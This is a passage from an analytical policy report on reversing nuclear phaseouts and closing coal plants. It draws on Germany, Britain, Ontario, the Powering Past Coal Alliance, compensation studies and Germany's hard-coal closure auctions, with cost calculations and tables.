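Radiant compares these costs with an average wholesale price of €90 per megawatt-hour in 2025. The arithmetic is plausible given its assumptions. At a return of 7.38 percent, the rate behind Radiant's higher figures, recovering €1.7 billion over 30 years takes about €142 million a year, or €14 for each of the plant's 10.3 million megawatt-hours. Fuel, staff and maintenance account for the rest. If rebuilding Neckarwestheim II cost three times as much, its electricity would still cost only about €70 per megawatt-hour. New reactors are far more expensive. Rebuilding Neckarwestheim II is estimated to cost roughly €1,300 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with €10,000 to €20,000 for the small reactors that Italy hopes to build.

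The comparison makes the reactors look somewhat better than they are, because a plant that runs around the clock also sells power when it is worth nothing. By the AfD's own count, German prices were negative for 573 hours in 2025, about 7 percent of the year. The condition of the parts is a more serious source of doubt. Once a plant closes, many components no longer have a safety function, and the owner stops inspecting and maintaining them to the old standard. According to the ministry in Stuttgart, this happens well before anyone dismantles them. A pump that is still in place may therefore need replacing, or at least a long series of tests, and nobody can reliably estimate the cost without access to the plant. The Greens went further in May, calling an earlier Radiant study pseudoscientific because it relied on newspaper articles and anonymous statements, and saying that a restart would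 in effect be a new build. Radiant's cost estimates are best read as a lower limit.

The SPD and the former managers disagree less about timing than it seems. Radiant assumes that dismantling stops and preparations begin in January 2027. Neckarwestheim II would then return to service at the end of 2030 and Philippsburg 2 in 2032. A restart would therefore not help with the gas crisis of 2026, as the SPD argues, but it could still be worthwhile over the following decades, as the former managers argue.

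Philippsburg 2 closed a little over three years before Neckarwestheim II, and Radiant expects rebuilding it to take 16 months longer and cost €2.7 billion more. Two plants are too few to work out a rate, and they differed in other ways. Still, these estimates come from people who want a restart, and they imply that the cost of reversing a closure rises quickly once demolition begins.

### Gas, elections, climate and data centres

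Gas crises have mainly affected when phaseouts were undone. Russia's invasion of Ukraine led Belgium to extend the lives of two reactors within weeks, and the conflict in the Middle East was Spain's reason for keeping Almaraz. In Taiwan, the fuel crisis had pushed Taipower's gas costs more than NT$70 billion (about $2.15 billion) above their prewar level by the end of August 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom*), and business groups demanded a faster restart. But a gas crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient to undo a phaseout. Sweden lifted its ban in 2010 without a crisis, and Yoon had promised to end the South Korean phaseout before Russia invaded. Germany had one of the worst gas shocks in Europe but kept its reactors only fifteen weeks longer.

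Changes of government explain more of the reversals. New majorities ended the policy in Sweden, South Korea and Japan, and repealed the law in Belgium. Voters can bring this about without having nuclear power in mind. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) stresses that energy did not decide Spain's election, in which voters' grievances included housing and inflation. A phaseout that takes decades has to survive several elections about other issues. Timing helped the German law survive. The SPD and the Greens were in power when gas prices rose in 2022, and by the time the CDU returned to the chancellery, the reactors were already being dismantled.

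Supporters of nuclear power use climate targets as an argument, but the targets seem to have forced few decisions. Sweden's government cited the climate when it lifted the ban, and so did South Korea's. Spain, however, cut its emissions by 21 percent between 2018 and 2025 under a government committed to closing reactors, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Roughly three-fifths of the fall came from renewables. A country can meet its targets without nuclear power for a time, particularly if its reactors keep running while it builds substitutes, as Spain's have.

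Demand from data centres is the newest of these forces. The best evidence is the American restarts, where Microsoft and Google have committed money to reactors that the owners had given up on. Two of the three projects depend on such deals, while the third relies on public loans and ordinary customers instead. In Taiwan the opposition argued that the chip and AI industries need nuclear power. In Europe the effect is harder to find. Most of the reversals in the table began before the AI boom, and Spain's PP treats better grid connections for data centres as a separate policy from keeping reactors open. Data centres make an existing reactor more valuable, which gives its owner more reason to fight a closing date.

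### How well phaseouts last

Germany's 2011 law and Italy's 1987 exit have each survived a change of government and a shock that made going back attractive, although Italy is now preparing to build again. South Korea's plan fell at the first change of government. Belgium's law survived several changes of government, but only because each new government postponed the difficult part, and it did not survive the 2022 crisis intact. Spain's plan has already been weakened by one shock and will probably not outlast the new government. Taiwan's phaseout has faced a shock but not yet a change of government, since the party behind it still holds the presidency.

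Plant closures have lasted much better than phaseout policies. None of the reactors that shut permanently under the phaseouts in the table had generated power again by early December 2026. For the fourth test question, a promise to close a plant later is therefore poor evidence that a society will give up the technology, and the number of plants already closed is much better evidence.

Germany's phaseout has held partly because reopening a plant would now cost billions and take at least four years, so it may not show that Germans would make the same choice again. Defenders of the claim that societies never give up productive technology can fairly cite this, and how readily governments have kept reactors that were still running. But most of these reversals saved existing plants, and far fewer led to new ones. Sweden lifted its ban on new reactors in 2010, and by the end of 2025 no company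 had begun to build one there. If Taiwan restarts Maanshan, it will be the first country to bring back a plant after completing a nuclear phaseout, though the plant will not yet have been dismantled.

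## Closing coal plants when a substitute is at hand

Coal has had a good substitute since about 1990, when efficient gas plants became available. It is therefore harder with coal than with nuclear power to tell whether a plant closed for political or commercial reasons.

### Two declines in Britain

Britain opened the world's first coal-fired power station in London in 1882 and closed its last, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, on 30 September 2024. Coal declined twice in that period.

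The first decline, in the 1990s, had mostly commercial causes. A 1988 EU directive raised coal plants' costs by making them cut their sulphur emissions, but gas was also getting cheaper and the new combined-cycle gas plants were more efficient. The government privatised the electricity industry and relaxed its limits on burning gas for power. Companies then built about 20,000 megawatts of gas capacity by the early 2000s, according to Energy UK, the industry's trade association. Coal's share of generation halved within ten years, then rose and fell with the price of gas for more than a decade.

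The second decline began after 2012:

| Year | Coal's share of generation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 65% | Companies start building gas plants |
| 2000 | 32% | |
| 2012 | 39% | |
| 2013 | 37% | British carbon tax begins |
| 2014 | 30% | |
| 2015 | 22% | Tax reaches £18 a tonne; government pledges to end coal power by 2025 |
| 2016 | 9% | Gas prices fall; last closures under the EU's 2001 rules are complete |
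| 2017 | 7% | First full day without coal power |
| 2019 | 2% | |
| 2020 | 2% | |
| 2021 | 2% | Government moves the end date to October 2024 |
| 2022 | 2% | Gas prices soar |
| 2023 | 1% | |
| From October 2024 | 0% | |

Most of these figures come from Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal* and Mayo's (2024) report for the energy think tank Ember, *The UK's journey to a coal power phase-out*. The 2013 and 2014 figures come from *U.K. Coal Usage/Consumption 1960-2025*, by the data aggregator Macrotrends.

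Several policies were pushing coal out at the same time. An EU directive of 2001 required the owners of old plants either to fit equipment to meet new limits on air pollution, or to run the plant for at most 20,000 hours from 2008 and close it by the end of 2015. That is about 2,500 hours a year, less than a third of the time. The owners had to choose by 2004, long before Britain taxed carbon, and many chose to close.

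Britain had also stopped building coal plants, and its last new unit opened in 1986. In 2007 campaigners climbed the chimney of the Kingsnorth power station in Kent to protest against plans for a new plant there. The developer, E.On, postponed the plant in 2009 and cancelled it in 2010. A 2013 law then limited new plants to 450 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, about half of what a coal plant emits. As a result, no owner had a young plant to defend, whereas Germany and the United States both built new coal capacity around 2010. Few miners remained to defend coal either, since the industry's workforce had fallen from more than 700,000 in the 1950s to under 50,000 by 1990.

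Wind and solar power grew from 6 percent of generation in 2012 to 34 percent in 2023, and electricity demand fell by 16 percent. From 2014, the government auctioned contracts that guaranteed new wind and solar farms a fixed price for their power. These contracts greatly helped offshore wind but came too late to explain the collapse of coal. Leroutier (2021), in *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation*, calculates that farms with such contracts avoided at most 0.3 percent of the power sector's emissions between 2013 and 2017, because few were running yet.

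Gas plants initially replaced much of Britain's coal power. Gas generation jumped from 100 million megawatt-hours in 2015 to 143 million in 2016, then fell back to 101 million by 2023 as renewables and lower demand replaced the extra gas. Britain didn't need to build anything to switch from coal to gas, because in 2012 it already had about 30,000 megawatts of gas capacity, which on average produced less than a third of what it could.

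### The carbon price at which gas beats coal

Since 2005, power companies in the EU have had to hold a tradable allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The price of allowances collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis. The British government wanted a minimum price, known as the carbon price floor, so from April 2013 it charged power plants a tax on top of the EU price. The tax started at about £5 a tonne and reached £18 in April 2015. The government had planned further increases but froze the tax there after businesses complained about electricity costs.

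The tax raises the cost of coal power more than that of gas power. The running cost of a megawatt-hour of electricity is roughly

(fuel price + carbon price × emissions per unit of fuel) ÷ efficiency,

where the fuel price and the emissions are per megawatt-hour of heat, and efficiency is the share of that heat that the plant turns into electricity. Abrell, Kosch and Rausch (2021), in *How Effective Is Carbon Pricing?*, give the figures for Britain. An average coal plant had an efficiency of 38 percent and emitted 0.34 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of heat. An average gas plant had an efficiency of 51 percent and emitted 0.20 tonnes. In 2016 coal cost €8.12 per megawatt-hour of heat and gas €14.38, which gives these running costs:

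| Euros per megawatt-hour of electricity, 2016 | Coal plant | Gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 21.4 | 28.2 |
| Carbon at the EU price of €5.26 a tonne | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| **Running cost without the British tax** | **26.1** | **30.3** |
| Carbon at the full British price of €26.86 a tonne | 24.0 | 10.5 |
| **Running cost with the British tax** | **45.4** | **38.7** |

Without the tax, the coal plant would have been about €4 cheaper to run than the gas plant, but with it the gas plant was almost €7 cheaper. For each megawatt-hour of electricity, the coal plant saves €6.8 on fuel but emits 0.5 tonnes more carbon dioxide, so gas becomes cheaper when the carbon price rises above 6.8 ÷ 0.5, or about €13.60 a tonne.

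That threshold depends heavily on fuel prices. The same calculation for earlier years gives:

| Year | Carbon price without the tax | Carbon price with the tax | Price at which gas beats coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | €7 | – | €41 |
| 2013 | €5 | €11 | €58 |
| 2014 | €6 | €18 | €38 |
| 2015 | €7 | €32 | €38 |
| 2016 | €5 | €27 | €14 |

For average plants, gas became cheaper than coal only in 2016, because of both the carbon tax and the fall in gas prices. Coal would still have been cheaper with the 2016 carbon price at 2015 fuel prices, or with the lower gas prices but no tax.

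Coal lost ground before 2016 partly because old plants were shutting down, as their owners had chosen, and partly because some plants were more efficient than others. Some British gas plants had an efficiency of 58 percent and some coal plants only 37 percent. In 2015, such a gas plant was cheaper to run than such a coal plant once the carbon price exceeded about €24 per tonne of CO2, well below the €32 that owners were paying.

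### How much the tax did

Every large power plant in Great Britain paid the tax, so economists have no untaxed British plants to compare them with. Abrell and colleagues instead trained a machine-learning model on each plant's hourly output from 2009 to 2016. The tax rate had changed only a few times, but a carbon tax affects a plant's decisions in the same way as a higher coal price, so they could estimate its effect from the many daily changes in fuel prices. Comparing the model's predictions of each plant's output with and without the tax, they found that between 2013 and 2016 the tax replaced 46 million megawatt-hours of coal power, about 15 percent of the total, and cut emissions by 6.2 percent, at a cost of about €18 per tonne avoided.

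Leroutier estimated a much larger effect with a synthetic control, the method Loiacono and colleagues used for Germany's nuclear phaseout. Average annual emissions from British power plants between 2013 and 2017 were 20 to 26 percent lower than in a weighted mix of other EU countries, which were subject to the same EU rules.

The two estimates are closer than they seem. Abrell and colleagues treated every plant closure as if it would have happened without the tax, and measured only the switch to gas among the remaining plants. Leroutier attributes about a third of her lower estimate to that kind of switch, or about 7 percent of emissions, which is close to Abrell and colleagues' result. Another third came from closures of high-emitting plants. The last third came from plants that were already under pressure from the EU's air pollution rules and reacted differently in Britain because they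 also faced a high carbon price. This part is the least certain, because the owners of many of them had agreed to close them by the end of 2015 anyway. The effect of the tax probably lies between the two estimates. Britain's power-sector emissions fell by 57 percent between 2012 and 2017, so cheaper gas, EU rules, lower demand and renewables must explain a large part of the decline.

The switch was cheap. Leroutier puts the total emissions cut in Abrell and colleagues' study at 26 million tonnes, which at €18 a tonne comes to less than €500 million over four years.

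### What the 2015 pledge added

When Amber Rudd, then the energy secretary, announced in 2015 that coal power should end by 2025, coal's share had already fallen from 39 to 22 percent. By January 2018, when the government published its plan to carry this out, it was about 7 percent. The Powering Past Coal Alliance's *UK government policy ushers coal towards retirement* acknowledges that coal had already "suffered a significant blow" from the carbon price floor, but says the pledge forced the few owners who still saw a future for their plants to plan for closure.

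Gas prices rose sharply in 2022, which would normally have brought coal back. By the calculation above, each €10 rise in the price of a megawatt-hour of gas raises the carbon price needed to keep gas cheaper than coal by about €39. But Mayo reports that Britain's shift away from coal did not reverse. Few coal plants were left, and the pledged closing date gave their owners no reason to invest in them. Four units at the Drax power station in Yorkshire had already switched to burning wood. The pledge therefore explains little of the fall from 39 percent to 2 percent, but it probably explains why the last 2 percent disappeared. In 2025, its first full calendar year without coal power, Britain generated 293.6 million megawatt-hours of electricity, slightly more than the year before, according to the UK government's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 5* (2026).

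### Ontario decided first

In Ontario, Canada's most populous province, politicians promised to end coal power before they had anything to replace it with. Coal plants generated a quarter of the province's electricity in 2003. The campaign against them was more about health than climate. *Phasing Out Coal*, from the Canadian sustainable development institute IISD, recounts that the Ontario Medical Association published a study linking coal power to illness in 1998, and that all three major parties supported a phaseout at the 2003 election. The Liberals won and promised to close every coal plant by 2007.

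They missed that date by seven years. In 2006 the government paused the plan after a technical report cast doubt on it, and a 2007 regulation set a new deadline of the end of 2014. The Ontario Clean Air Alliance, a coalition of health professionals, unions, local governments and environmental groups, had kept campaigning after the election. According to The Philanthropist's *How philanthropy supported the biggest GHG reduction in North American history* (2026), its director, Jack Gibbons, believes the plants would never have closed if it had stopped in 2003. Gibbons has an interest in saying so, but *Coal Phase Out* (2021), an academic history, also describes the phaseout as unlikely without the alliance. The last plant, at Thunder Bay, stopped burning coal in April 2014, and the province passed a law banning coal power in 2015.

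The Government of Ontario's *The End of Coal* gives the province's electricity mix before and after:

| Source | Share of generation, 2003 | Share of generation, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25% | 0% |
| Nuclear | 42% | 60% |
| Hydropower | 23% | 24% |
| Gas | 11% | 9% |
| Other renewables | 0% | 7% |

Ontario added 5,500 megawatts of gas capacity, but gas's share of generation fell. The gas plants replaced the coal plants as a source of power on demand, while reactors, including two units at the Bruce nuclear station that returned to service in 2012, supplied most of the energy. The grid operator didn't let the coal plants close until the gas plants had run reliably through two or three summer and winter peaks. Ontario's coal phaseout therefore depended on nuclear power, which Germany was giving up in the same years.

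Market prices alone would probably have reduced coal power in Ontario, but not to zero by 2014. Shale drilling later lowered gas prices across North America, but Ontario's neighbours Michigan and Ohio still got 28 and 31 percent of their electricity from coal in 2019.

The main dispute is about what Ontario gained. A study for the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets, compared air pollution in Toronto, Hamilton and Ottawa between 2005 and 2014. Mining Weekly's *Ontario's costly coal phase-out had little effect on reducing air pollution* reports that the study found less improvement than the government had forecast. The economist Ross McKitrick, who co-wrote the study, also pointed to the province's sharply rising energy costs.

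The government's emissions figures partly support the criticism. The power sector's direct emissions of fine particles fell only slightly, from 1,787 tonnes in 2005 to 1,613 in 2014. But its sulphur emissions fell from 114,000 tonnes to about 440, and sulphur dioxide forms fine particles downwind, often far from the plant, so measurements in three cities would miss some of the benefit. The climate gain is clearer, since the sector's greenhouse gas emissions fell from 33 to 5 million tonnes a year. *Coal Phase Out* calls the phaseout a political success but labels the government's wider handling of electricity a "Political Failure", which suggests that coal was only part of the reason for voters' anger.

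### Who promises to stop burning coal

In 2017 Britain and Canada launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to phase out coal plants that don't capture their carbon. In *Prospects for powering past coal*, Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues (2019) estimated how much the promises would cut emissions. They compared each member's closing date with the age at which its coal plants had normally retired since 2000, and counted only the emissions avoided by closing plants before that age.

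The alliance then had 30 national and 22 regional members, many of them without any coal plants, and together they held 4.4 percent of the world's coal capacity. Their pledges would retire 46 percent of their coal plants early and avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. The world's existing coal plants would emit about 150 times as much over their remaining lives. The estimate of avoided emissions depends on how long the plants would otherwise have run, and it halves if gas replaces the coal. It falls to 0.5 billion tonnes if the plants last 30 years and rises to 2.5 billion if they last 50, which is still a small fraction of what existing plants worldwide would emit.

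Most members had promised to close their plants at about the age when the plants would have closed anyway. Britain's coal plants would have averaged 53 years old at its 2025 deadline, whereas British plants had typically retired at 44. Italy was giving up more, since its plants would have averaged 38 years old at its own 2025 deadline, ten years younger than usual. The clearest exception was the Netherlands, which promised to close by 2030 three plants that had opened only in 2015.

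Jewell and colleagues also compared members with non-members among the 69 countries that got at least 1 percent of their electricity from coal. The best predictors of membership were a small share of coal in the electricity mix and a high score for the functioning of government, an index covering transparency, corruption and undue influence on politicians. Members were also richer. Countries with worse air pollution were no more likely to join. With only 14 members among the 69 countries, the statistics can't separate causes that tend to occur together, such as wealth and clean government. The pattern still fits the cases, since the countries that promise to give up coal tend to be those that need it least and can best afford to replace it.

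### How fast countries have given up a fuel

In *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021) studied declines in coal, oil and gas power in 105 countries, and in world regions, between 1960 and 2018. They measured how far a fuel's annual output fell over ten years as a share of total electricity supply. For example, if coal power falls from 50 to 30 million megawatt-hours a year while total supply stays at 100 million, the decline is 20 percent.

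Including recent pledges, they found 147 declines of more than 5 percent in a decade. Ten of the 11 declines above 30 percent happened in small countries, which generated less than 50 million megawatt-hours a year, about a sixth of Britain's present output. Among countries that generated between 100 million and a billion megawatt-hours, almost none exceeded 25 percent, the exception being Britain's coal decline of 30 percent between 2007 and 2017. The United States reached 19 percent between 2008 and 2018. The only notable decline worldwide was in oil, which lost 5 percent of the electricity supply between 1977 and 1987.

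In the larger systems, a fuel declined quickly when another source replaced it or when demand collapsed, as it did in the former Soviet Union in the 1990s. France and Japan cut oil power after the oil crises of the 1970s by building nuclear, coal or gas plants. Their governments did this because they feared for their oil supply, and climate policy played no part. Vinichenko and colleagues conclude that many scenarios for limiting global warming to 1.5°C require coal to decline in Asia faster than any large system has managed. They count declines whatever the cause, so it's unclear from their data how many were deliberate. Future declines could also be faster, especially now that solar power is much cheaper than it was in most of these cases. Still, their findings suggest that how fast a country gives up a fuel depends more on its substitutes than on the closing date it sets.

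### Germany's coal exit in the gas crisis of 2026

The war on Iran that began in 2026 has made gas expensive again, while Germany is partway through a coal phaseout that relies on gas plants for backup. A 2020 law ends coal power by 2038 at the latest and limits how much coal capacity may remain until then. Germany first paid owners to close plants early, and the Federal Network Agency can now order closures without payment, starting with the oldest plants.

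Collins and Wettengel (2026) report in *German regulator says no new coal operation bans needed* that Germany's regulator announced in September 2026 that enough coal plants had left the market to bring capacity below the limit for 2029. It was the third time Germany had met its targets without forced closures, which EnBW attributes to the EU carbon price and cheap renewables.

Policy as well as the market is closing the plants, because the carbon price is itself a policy. The price is also easier to weaken than a closing date, since a government can let it fall without repealing a phaseout. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a modelling study, found that holding the carbon price down without supporting green investment leads existing fossil plants to run more and leaves the power system more exposed to gas price shocks.

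The crisis has nevertheless reopened the German debate over closing coal plants. Chancellor Merz has said closures may have to slow if energy runs short. Some politicians and energy companies want reserve coal plants to return to the market, which according to the consultancy Montel would lower wholesale electricity prices by up to 5 percent in 2027 and raise the power sector's emissions by up to 10 percent. The government has so far prepared a narrower measure. *Germany plans to ready coal and oil power plants for gas emergency* (Amelang, 2026) describes a draft law that would require owners to keep reserve plants, and those due to close in 2026 or 2027, ready with enough coal for 30 days. The plants could run only if the government formally declared a gas shortage, and the law would expire in March 2028.

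Germany did much the same in 2022, when more than a dozen plants returned to the market under rules that lapsed in March 2024. The return was temporary, since coal capacity is now lower than the law requires. If the new law works in the same way, it will interrupt the phaseout without reversing it.

The closing date in the Rhineland is in more danger. In 2022 the government and the energy company RWE agreed to end lignite power there by 2030, eight years before the national deadline. The state's premier, Hendrik Wüst, now doubts that date (Amelang, 2026, *NRW state premier casts doubt on 2030 coal exit in Rhineland*), because the substitute may not be ready in time. In November 2026 RWE won public support for three gas plants in the state, totalling 2,100 megawatts, but they have until 2031 to start. The agreement lets the government keep RWE's last three lignite units, about 3,000 megawatts,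 in reserve until the end of 2033. RWE's chief executive maintains that the 2030 date stands.

By law the government had to review the coal exit by 15 August 2026, but it postponed the report until 2027 to include the results of the auctions for gas plants. The Express Tribune's *Germany may continue to run some coal plants* (2026) reported that traders took the delay as a sign that some lignite plants may run longer. The AfD, which leads the national polls, wants to reverse the coal exit.

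So far the crisis has affected coal less than nuclear power. Spain extended the operation of a nuclear plant within months of the price rise, while coal plants in Germany have continued to close because of market conditions. One reason is that coal plants must pay for their carbon emissions and reactors don't. Another is that Germany can put a coal plant in reserve and bring it back in an emergency, which makes closing it less risky.

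### Did these countries give up a productive technology?

Without the tax, an average British coal plant in 2016 would have cost €4 less per megawatt-hour to run than a gas plant. It was productive for its owner, and a political decision made it unprofitable. But it also emitted half a tonne more carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. At the $50 a tonne that Jarvis and colleagues used for Germany, that is $25 of extra damage, before counting any deaths from smoke. With that damage included, the coal power Britain gave up was a net loss for the country, even though it had been profitable for plant owners.

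Coal is therefore weaker evidence than German nuclear power against the broad claim that societies never give up productive technology. The coal cases show that governments will close plants even when the owners lose profits, but not that a country will knowingly make itself poorer. They are also barely relevant to the narrow claim about technologies with no substitute, because Britain had idle gas plants and Ontario had idle reactors.

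Ontario's decision is the strongest of the three cases. The province committed to closing its coal plants before a substitute was ready, spent eleven years building one, and kept its ban after a Conservative government replaced the Liberals in 2018. But it still needed the substitute, and when that was late, the politicians postponed the closures, as the German government may now do in the Rhineland.

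## Paying those who lose

A substitute replaces a closed plant's electricity, but not the owner's profit, the workers' wages or a mining town's tax revenue. These losses fall on a small number of people who know what they stand to lose, while millions of people each gain a little. The losers therefore have more reason to fight. *The cost of phasing out coal* (Nacke, 2023), a Chalmers University thesis, reviews how they do it. Companies lobby or refit old plants to meet new rules, and strong unions have access to decision-makers. Owners resist more when their plants are young, because early closure then costs them more.

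Compensation can win over some of these opponents. A government can offer it in exchange for the owners' consent, earlier closing dates and a promise not to sue. The money is a transfer from taxpayers to the losers, so it adds little to the phaseout's total cost to the country, unless foreigners own the plants. But it changes who bears that cost, which can decide whether a phaseout becomes law.

### Who pays and who receives

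Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, looked for every national pledge to end coal power by a stated date and found 43. They then searched laws, budgets and government websites for public money promised to companies, workers or regions that would lose from the phaseout, and asked coal experts which cases they had missed. They found such policies in 24 countries, including 23 of the 43 with pledges and South Africa, which has not set an end date. Every country with both a large coal fleet and an ambitious pledge pays. Most of the 20 pledging countries that don't pay, including Britain, had few coal plants left and little or no mining.

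Compensation totals $209 billion (range $163 billion to $258 billion). Germany ($66 billion), Indonesia ($55 billion), Vietnam ($43 billion), Poland ($15 billion) and South Korea ($12 billion) account for about nine-tenths of it. More than half of the money comes from abroad. The Montreal Protocol's fund for poorer countries used the same arrangement long before. No country spends more than 0.1 percent of its economic output a year from its own budget.

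Part of the headline figure is a projection. Rich countries have promised money to Indonesia and Vietnam under Just Energy Transition Partnerships, which run for three to five years. Nacke and colleagues count $98 billion for the two countries because they assume that the payments will continue until both have given up coal, but the donors had committed only $16 billion. Without that assumption, the worldwide total would be about $127 billion.

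Workers receive little of the money directly. The partnerships, including one with South Africa, send $107 billion to national governments without specifying how to divide it. Of the remaining $102 billion, regional authorities get about $66 billion, coal companies $23 billion and renewable energy projects $14 billion. About $6 billion goes to unemployment benefits and retraining, in only four countries. The published categories add up to slightly more than $102 billion. Regions may spend part of their money on retraining, so the workers' share could be somewhat higher.

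### The price per tonne

Nacke and colleagues also estimated how much carbon dioxide the pledges would avoid by closing plants earlier than is usual in each country, much as Jewell and colleagues did for the Powering Past Coal Alliance. Compensation averaged $37.50 per tonne avoided, with a range of $29 to $46. Across 39 countries, avoided emissions predicted the amount of compensation better than national wealth or the size of the coal industry did.

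Compensating the losers costs, on average, about as much per tonne as European companies have recently paid for the right to emit. The EU carbon price averaged €25 a tonne in 2020, €53 in 2021 and €81 in 2022. Indonesia and Vietnam would receive about $89 for each tonne avoided, and the other countries about $22. The lower figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on donors renewing their promises.

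China and India have the largest coal fleets and have not pledged to phase them out. Nacke and colleagues worked out what they would need if they did so fast enough to meet the Paris climate targets and compensated losers at the average rate:

| | Emissions avoided, billion tonnes | Compensation, trillion dollars (range) |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1.5°C target | 60 | 2.2 (1.2–5.3) |
| China, 2°C target | 43 | 1.6 (1.1–4.8) |
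| India, 1.5°C target | 26 | 1.0 (0.5–1.6) |
| India, 2°C target | 21 | 0.8 (0.5–1.3) |

The yearly cost for the two countries together would roughly equal the world's official development aid in 2021, which was $176 billion. The figures are rough because they apply a rate from much smaller phaseouts. At $22 a tonne, the 1.5°C total would be $1.9 trillion instead of $3.2 trillion, and at $89 a tonne it would be $7.7 trillion. Even the lowest total is far more than donors have offered anyone.

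The study's title calls compensation "necessary", which goes further than the data. Every large country with an ambitious pledge pays compensation, so there is none that tried to do without it for comparison. Governments may pay because they could not otherwise pass the law, or because paying is easier than a fight they would have won.

### Germany's coal law

Germany's coal phaseout is the most expensive example. In 2018 the government appointed a Coal Commission with members from politics, business and civil society, which proposed ending coal power by 2038 and compensating those who would lose out. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) records that the government also considered three options that would have cost it less. Relying on the EU carbon market would have left it unable to plan which plants closed when. A national minimum carbon price, like Britain's,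 would have raised costs for industry and might have closed too many plants at once. Closing plants by law without payment would have interfered more with the owners' property rights.

The 2020 law and the accompanying aid treat regions, lignite companies and hard-coal companies differently. Most of the money goes to the regions. All the coal companies and workers in the study by Nacke and colleagues receive about $29 billion in total, so at least $37 billion of Germany's $66 billion must go to regional development.

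The German government negotiated lignite closures directly with the owners. Lignite is too bulky to transport far, so each plant depends on a nearby mine and the two have to close together. RWE and LEAG also owned 90 percent of the capacity, which left too few bidders for a competitive auction. RWE agreed to €2.6 billion in compensation and LEAG to as much as €1.75 billion, and RWE's contract rules out lawsuits. In 2022, RWE agreed to bring its exit forward to 2030 for no extra money, but it could run two older units for 15 more months during the energy crisis.

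Under EU law the European Commission had to approve the payments, and it had doubts. Germany's first calculation of RWE's and LEAG's lost profits assumed that the plants could otherwise have run for another 48 to 70 years. A new calculation for RWE counted profits only until the end of 2026 and still found a loss of €2.2 billion, more than the compensation's present value of €1.7 billion. The Commission approved the payment in December 2023. But the new calculation relied partly on the electricity prices that traders expected in 2021 and 2022, when power had become extremely expensive. The government had set the compensation in 2020, before anyone foresaw those prices, so the calculation justified it only afterwards.

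### How the hard-coal auctions worked

Owners of hard-coal plants could bid for a payment to stop burning coal. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) ranked the bids, lowest first, by the price per megawatt divided by the plant's past yearly emissions per megawatt. If one owner asked €60,000 per megawatt for a plant that had emitted 4,000 tonnes per megawatt a year, and another asked €45,000 for a plant that had emitted 2,000, the first bid would score 15 and the second 22.5. The dirtier plant would rank first although its owner asked for more.

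Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020) reports that the agency wanted to close 4,000 megawatts in the first round and accepted eleven bids for 4,788 megawatts. These bids ranged from €6,047 to €150,000 per megawatt, below a ceiling of €165,000, and each winner received what it had asked for. The average was €66,259, so the round cost €317 million (4,788 × €66,259). At the ceiling price, the same capacity would have cost €790 million.

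The cost per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided depends on how long the plants would otherwise have run. If they had produced at full power for 2,500 hours a year and emitted 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, each megawatt of capacity would have emitted 2,000 tonnes a year. If gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour replaced them, closing them would avoid only half of that.

| If the plants would otherwise have closed | Clean power replaces coal | Gas replaces coal |
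|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | €17 a tonne | €33 a tonne |
| After 10 years | €3 a tonne | €7 a tonne |

Assuming gas replaced the coal power, the payments cost less per tonne of emissions avoided than the 2020 carbon price if the plants would otherwise have run for more than about two years and eight months. The emissions saving also depends on the EU carbon market, because other companies can use a closed plant's unused allowances unless the government cancels them. The coal law provides for cancellation, but the cost per tonne would be higher if Germany cancelled too few.

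Competition had faded by the third round. Owners offered 2,133 megawatts when the agency wanted 2,481, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). Every bid won, including one at €155,000 per megawatt, and the average price rose to €102,799.

The law discouraged owners from holding out for more money by lowering the price ceiling over time and letting the agency close the oldest plants without compensation if owners offered too little capacity. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023) reports that in the last auction, owners offered only about 280 of the 542 megawatts the agency wanted, at €45,000 to €85,200 per megawatt. The agency therefore ordered EnBW to stop burning coal at a unit of nearly 780 megawatts, without compensation. Over seven rounds, it paid for the closure of 41 plants totalling about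 10,700 megawatts and ordered the closure of three more totalling 1,400 megawatts. Owners of hard-coal plants can no longer expect payment.

### What Germany owed its nuclear companies

Germany's reactor owners did not challenge the 2002 phaseout in court, but they sued over the 2011 law. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), a summary of the judgment, the judges upheld most of the law but found that the state owed the owners something for two of their losses:

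| What the owners lost | Did the state owe them? | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The extra generating allowances of 2010, about 12 years per reactor | No | The allowances were a political favour that the companies had held only briefly |
| Allowances from 2002 that two companies could not use up before the fixed dates | Yes | Parliament had granted them in return for the limits it imposed in 2002 |
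| Investments in reactors between the 2010 extension and the moratorium of March 2011 | Yes | Parliament itself had encouraged them |

The court also ruled that the law was not an expropriation, because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired the reactors. Parliament could respond to increased public fear after Fukushima, even though the accident had revealed no new danger in Germany, because the use of such a risky technology depends on public acceptance. The judges added that a different order of closing dates could have let the two companies use up their old allowances without delaying the final exit, so parliament could have avoided some of the compensation.

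Parliament took years to comply. It passed an amendment in 2018 that never took effect, and in 2020 the court told it to legislate again. Meanwhile Vattenfall, which is owned by the Swedish state, had brought a case before an international tribunal under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign energy investors sue governments outside the national courts. Vattenfall claimed €4.7 billion, according to IISD's *European Energy Disputes Update* (2021).

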